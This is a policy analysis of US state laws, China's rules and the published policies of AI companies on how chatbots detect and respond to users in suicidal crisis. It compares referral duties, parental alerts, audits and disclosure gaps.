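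SB 243 leaves most of the difficult decisions to the company. It has no rule on what the chatbot should do when a user refuses the referral, and it does not distinguish a passing wish to be dead from a plan to commit suicide that night. It does not require human review, alerts or calls to emergency services. It does not mention psychosis or mania, so a delusional user would not trigger any duty unless they also mentioned suicide or self-harm. The company must "measure" suicidal ideation, but the law does not specify a scale or an acceptable error rate, or assign anyone to check the results.

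SB 243 also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Three hours is a long time in a crisis, and the evidence that such reminders change behaviour is weak.

### Annual counts and the right to sue

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued in the preceding calendar year. The first reports should therefore cover 2026. The office will publish the data.

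The number of referrals is a poor measure of how well a system works. Suppose that two companies each have 1,500 users in crisis. One issues 2,000 referrals and reaches nearly all of these users. The other issues 20,000 but misses a third of the users in crisis, so it would report ten times as many referrals despite having the worse system. The reports also won't show how many people contacted a helpline. Companies can't add such figures because the law limits the report to the listed items, but they can publish them elsewhere.

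Earlier drafts of SB 243 were stricter. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, amendments replaced third-party audits with self-reporting, after which the bill lost some supporters.

A person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, lawyers' fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A company that shows the referral and publishes its protocol may not have violated the law, even if its chatbot then handles the conversation badly. But SB 243 does not replace duties under other laws. The Raine family's claims against OpenAI don't depend on it, and compliance would not by itself protect a company from a similar suit.

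No SB 243 case seems to have attracted public attention by December 2026, though a private claim in a local court could easily go unnoticed. State officials have used other laws. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against Character.AI as the first by a state over an AI chatbot. Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* mentions a letter in which 42 attorneys general warned that "sycophantic and delusional" replies may violate consumer protection and children's privacy laws. Those laws could apply to chatbot responses involving delusions, which SB 243 does not cover.

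### Adam's Law

The second California law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), is much more detailed, but nearly all of it concerns children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and OpenAI supported it. Its main duties take effect on 1 July 2027.

Under the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to connect to 988 or a similar helpline, or both. It could therefore comply by providing a call button, without alerting a parent during the crisis. It must tell a parent, if practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Many people have misunderstood this provision, which is the law's best known. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning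 teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the legislators who wrote the bill, also lists notice to a parent as a requirement.

The law sensibly requires companies that alert parents to tell the child they are doing so, and it waives the duty to notify if an alert could put the child at risk of serious harm. OpenAI's help page on parental notifications describes neither a warning to the teenager nor an exception for dangerous homes, so the company may have to add both by July 2027.

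The time limits are more worrying. By default, a child can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this. The section that sets these limits makes no exception for a child in crisis when the hour ends. Companies could keep a crisis conversation open and argue that the law's requirement for "timely in-service support" justifies it, but legislators could easily have written an explicit exception.

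Some adults may face the limits too. Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. If they choose the latter, they can lift the default limits only for users they know to be adults, so an adult who won't upload an identity document could lose access while in distress at night.

The timetable also appears to have a gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for minors and, as Eichen and Leong note, takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of its own duties begin. Unless another provision fills the gap, California will not require break reminders for minors in the first half of 2027.

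Adam's Law brings back the independent audits that were dropped from SB 243. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), companies must have existing chatbots audited by January 2029 and every two years after that. The auditor must describe how the company tested whether its safeguards work. The company sends a summary to the attorney general and publishes a shorter one, so outsiders will see only part of the evidence.

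### New York, Washington and Oregon

New York's law on AI companions came into force in November 2025, two months before SB 243. It also requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service, but the state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Washington and Oregon followed in March 2026. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets out how these two differ from California's:

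| | California (SB 243) | New York | Washington (HB 2225) | Oregon (SB 1546) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | November 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Covers chatbots that | Can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue | Can sustain a human-like relationship | Are designed to simulate companionship, in the ways New York lists |
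| When a user is suicidal | Refer to a crisis service | Refer to a crisis service | Refer to a crisis service, also for eating disorders | Refer to 988 with a link, then intervene further if the user remains suicidal |
| Reminders | Minors: take a break, every three hours | Everyone: this is AI, every three hours | Everyone: this is AI, every three hours, or hourly for minors | Minors: take a break, every three hours |
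| Published count of referrals | Yes, from July 2027 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who can enforce it | Injured users | Attorney general | Injured users, through consumer protection law | Injured users |

Oregon's law is the most interesting because it covers what happens after the referral. Companies must have a procedure for "additional intervention", based on clinical best practice, for users who continue to express suicidal thoughts. Gluck points out that the law does not define the term, so it is unclear whether companies must do more than offer resources. Even so, a chatbot that drops the subject after a user declines help once would probably not meet the requirement.

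The newer Oregon and Washington laws also define forbidden content more carefully than California's. Oregon's covers content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and Washington's adds descriptions of how to self-harm. Neither law discourages chatbots from asking about suicide. But Oregon's narrower definition of a covered chatbot may exclude a general assistant that rarely asks unprompted personal questions, so its better content rule could protect fewer people.

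Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists damages of $1,000 per violation in Oregon, while Gluck lists fixed damages only for California and Washington. Orrick also describes a Nebraska law that starts in July 2027, and a Tennessee law that has barred AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals since July 2026. Idaho has also passed a law, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). A nationwide company may find it simplest to follow the strictest version of each rule everywhere.

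### China's rules on human-like AI

China's regulators considered going much further. In December 2025 they published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the draft would require companies to prepare reply templates that comfort distressed users and encourage them to seek professional help. If a user clearly raised self-harm, a staff member would have to take over the conversation. Minors and elderly people would have to register a guardian or emergency contact, whom the company would alert. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up would suggest a pause.

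Of these proposals, a human takeover comes closest to a warm handoff, because the user gets help in the same conversation and doesn't have to call anyone or explain everything again. But according to the Carnegie Endowment, the legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. A company could reduce that risk by asking the user first.

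Having counsellors take over these conversations would also require a very large staff. Roughly 1.2 million OpenAI users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. At half an hour per user, responding to them would take 600,000 hours a week, or about 15,000 full-time counsellors, not including time spent on false positives.

The final rules may differ from the draft on any of these points, so the draft alone doesn't show that Chinese companies now have to provide human takeovers. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the final rules as interim measures on 10 April 2026. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that they took effect on 15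 July.

### Anthropic's published protocol

Anthropic has published a short suicide and self-harm protocol for Claude. Its wording closely follows SB 243, though it doesn't cite the law. It refers to "evidence-based" methods and to preventing the production of harmful content, and it ends with a warning that Claude may not be suitable for minors. Anthropic evidently thought it wise to comply, whether or not it considers Claude a companion chatbot.

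The protocol covers detection, Claude's replies, the crisis banner and evaluation. Anthropic writes that its detection systems are designed to recognise when someone asks how to help another person in distress, a case it doesn't mention in its other descriptions of the classifier. But the protocol lists only users' own suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and fiction on these themes, as triggers for the banner, so it is unclear whether someone seeking help for another person would see it.

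A brief section of Anthropic's protocol covers concerns that reach the company other than through its classifier, such as a report from a user or a third party. For these, Anthropic has internal procedures for assessing how specific and imminent the suicide risk is. The protocol describes no such assessment for conversations that the classifier flags. As written, a friend's report about a user may prompt an assessment of the danger, while the user's own statement of a plan to Claude leads to a banner and a supportive reply. This difference may be reasonable, since reports are presumably far rarer than flags and users may not expect staff to read their chats. But Anthropic doesn't explain it, or say what the company can do if it decides that the danger is imminent.

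The protocol does not name any scale or study behind its evidence-based methods or explain how Anthropic measures suicidal ideation. It also does not specify what Claude should do if the user refuses help, or whether Anthropic would ever alert a relative or contact the police. It refers readers to the company's blog for results.

The document still probably satisfies SB 243, because the law requires only "details" of the protocol. It is useful to users who want to know why a banner appeared, but would be less useful to someone deciding whether it is safe to tell Claude about a suicide plan, because that person needs to know who might read the message and what they might do.

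### What seven companies have disclosed

In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six AI developers for the Partnership on AI. They stressed that their tables were not a ranking. The two tables below start from theirs and add Character.AI and later announcements. The entries for Google, xAI and DeepSeek date from February, so these companies may have published more since. The Character.AI entries come from press coverage of its redesign for teenagers. "Undisclosed" means no known public statement.

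| Company | Detection | Reply policy | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classifiers, and notes on warning signs in earlier chats | Calm the exchange, keep talking and withhold dangerous details | Helplines in replies and a localised list |
| Anthropic | A classifier in its own app | Stay supportive and encourage contact with other people | A crisis banner, and helplines in replies |
| Google | A safety filter for dangerous content | Redirect to crisis resources without continuing the conversation | Crisis resources |
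| Meta | Llama Guard, which outside developers may use | No content that encourages self-harm | Left to developers who build on its models |
| xAI | Undisclosed | No content that promotes self-harm | Crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent |
| DeepSeek | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Character.AI | Undisclosed | For teenagers, stop at the first sign of self-harm | A helpline prompt |

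The companies disclose much less about what their staff do:

| Company | Human review | Alerts | Police or other emergency services | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A small team, before any alert about suicide | A trusted contact, or a linked parent | For threats to others, with no rule for suicide | Test scores for replies, none for alerts |
| Anthropic | An assessment when someone reports a concern, otherwise undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Test scores for replies, none for the banner |
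| Meta | For posts on Facebook and Instagram | For parents of teenagers, announced in 2026 | From Facebook and Instagram, planned for its chatbot | Number of emergency referrals, no outcomes |
| Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Character.AI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

A company whose policy is "undisclosed" may still respond to users in crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz found no policy on suicide in DeepSeek's terms of use, but DeepSeek's model still referred users to help in the audit by Nepal and colleagues. A product may also behave differently from its company's published policy. Google's policy describes stopping the conversation, but Gemini 3.7 Flash kept replying in the same audit, perhaps because the test did not use Google's app.

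OpenAI has disclosed the most, partly because it has built the most, and it has also faced the most pressure from lawsuits. Its record still has large gaps, but outsiders can criticise its alerts because it has described them. They cannot tell whether a Gemini or Grok user's message would ever reach a member of staff. If journalists and lawyers concentrate on the companies that disclose most, the others will learn to disclose less. A legal duty to publish removes some of the advantage of disclosing less, provided it covers general assistants and requires more than a summary.

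### Common standards and the phone number

The strongest argument for common standards is that users can't compare companies that write their own tests. OpenAI's scores for suicide and self-harm come from conversations that OpenAI chose, while Anthropic's come from a different set. In March 2026, the Partnership on AI convened more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organisations and research, including people who had experienced suicidal crises. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the participants broadly agreed that companies grading themselves by their own criteria was not good enough, and that a shared benchmark was a priority. Participants also suggested that a trusted third party could hold sensitive conversations for researchers to study.

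The workshop took place at OpenAI's offices, and an industry that helps write its own standards may prefer ones it already meets. But companies have the data and clinicians know what good care looks like, so a standard written without either would probably be worse. An International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) taskforce is also developing guidance for governments and the technology sector, with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries, according to IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*. About 73% of suicide deaths occur in those countries, where a rule that names 988 is no use.

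Common rules could end up checking only whether a phone number appeared, because that is easiest to check. Saltz and Leibowicz note that telling somebody to call 988 is not a safety plan, and that ending the conversation with a crisis number may not be adequate support even though it technically provides resources. Under SB 243, a company risks $1,000 per violation if it omits the referral, but it can show the number and close the chat without breaking any of the law's rules on crises.

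A duty to refer also adds little for the leading models, since the chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' audit nearly always made a referral in their first reply. Their weaknesses appeared later, when the user refused the referral. A referral rule is still worth keeping as a minimum because it may help users of small companion apps, whose makers might otherwise have no procedure.

Legislators would find it harder to prescribe the rest of the conversation. Even clinicians often disagree about what a good reply is, and a law that required one style could prevent companies from adopting a better one. Standardising what companies measure would make more sense. California could replace its count of referrals with the share of flags in a checked sample that were correct, an estimate of missed crises from a random sample of unflagged conversations, and the number of people who opened a helpline link.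 Companies would remain free to find out which replies work, though they would need users' permission to read the samples.

Adam's Law could lead to some of this sooner, because its auditors must document how companies tested their safeguards. The audits would add to SB 243 only if auditors required more proof than a screenshot of the banner. An auditor who asked how many children in crisis the classifier missed would produce the first independent figures on such failures, although the law allows the company to leave them out of the public summary.
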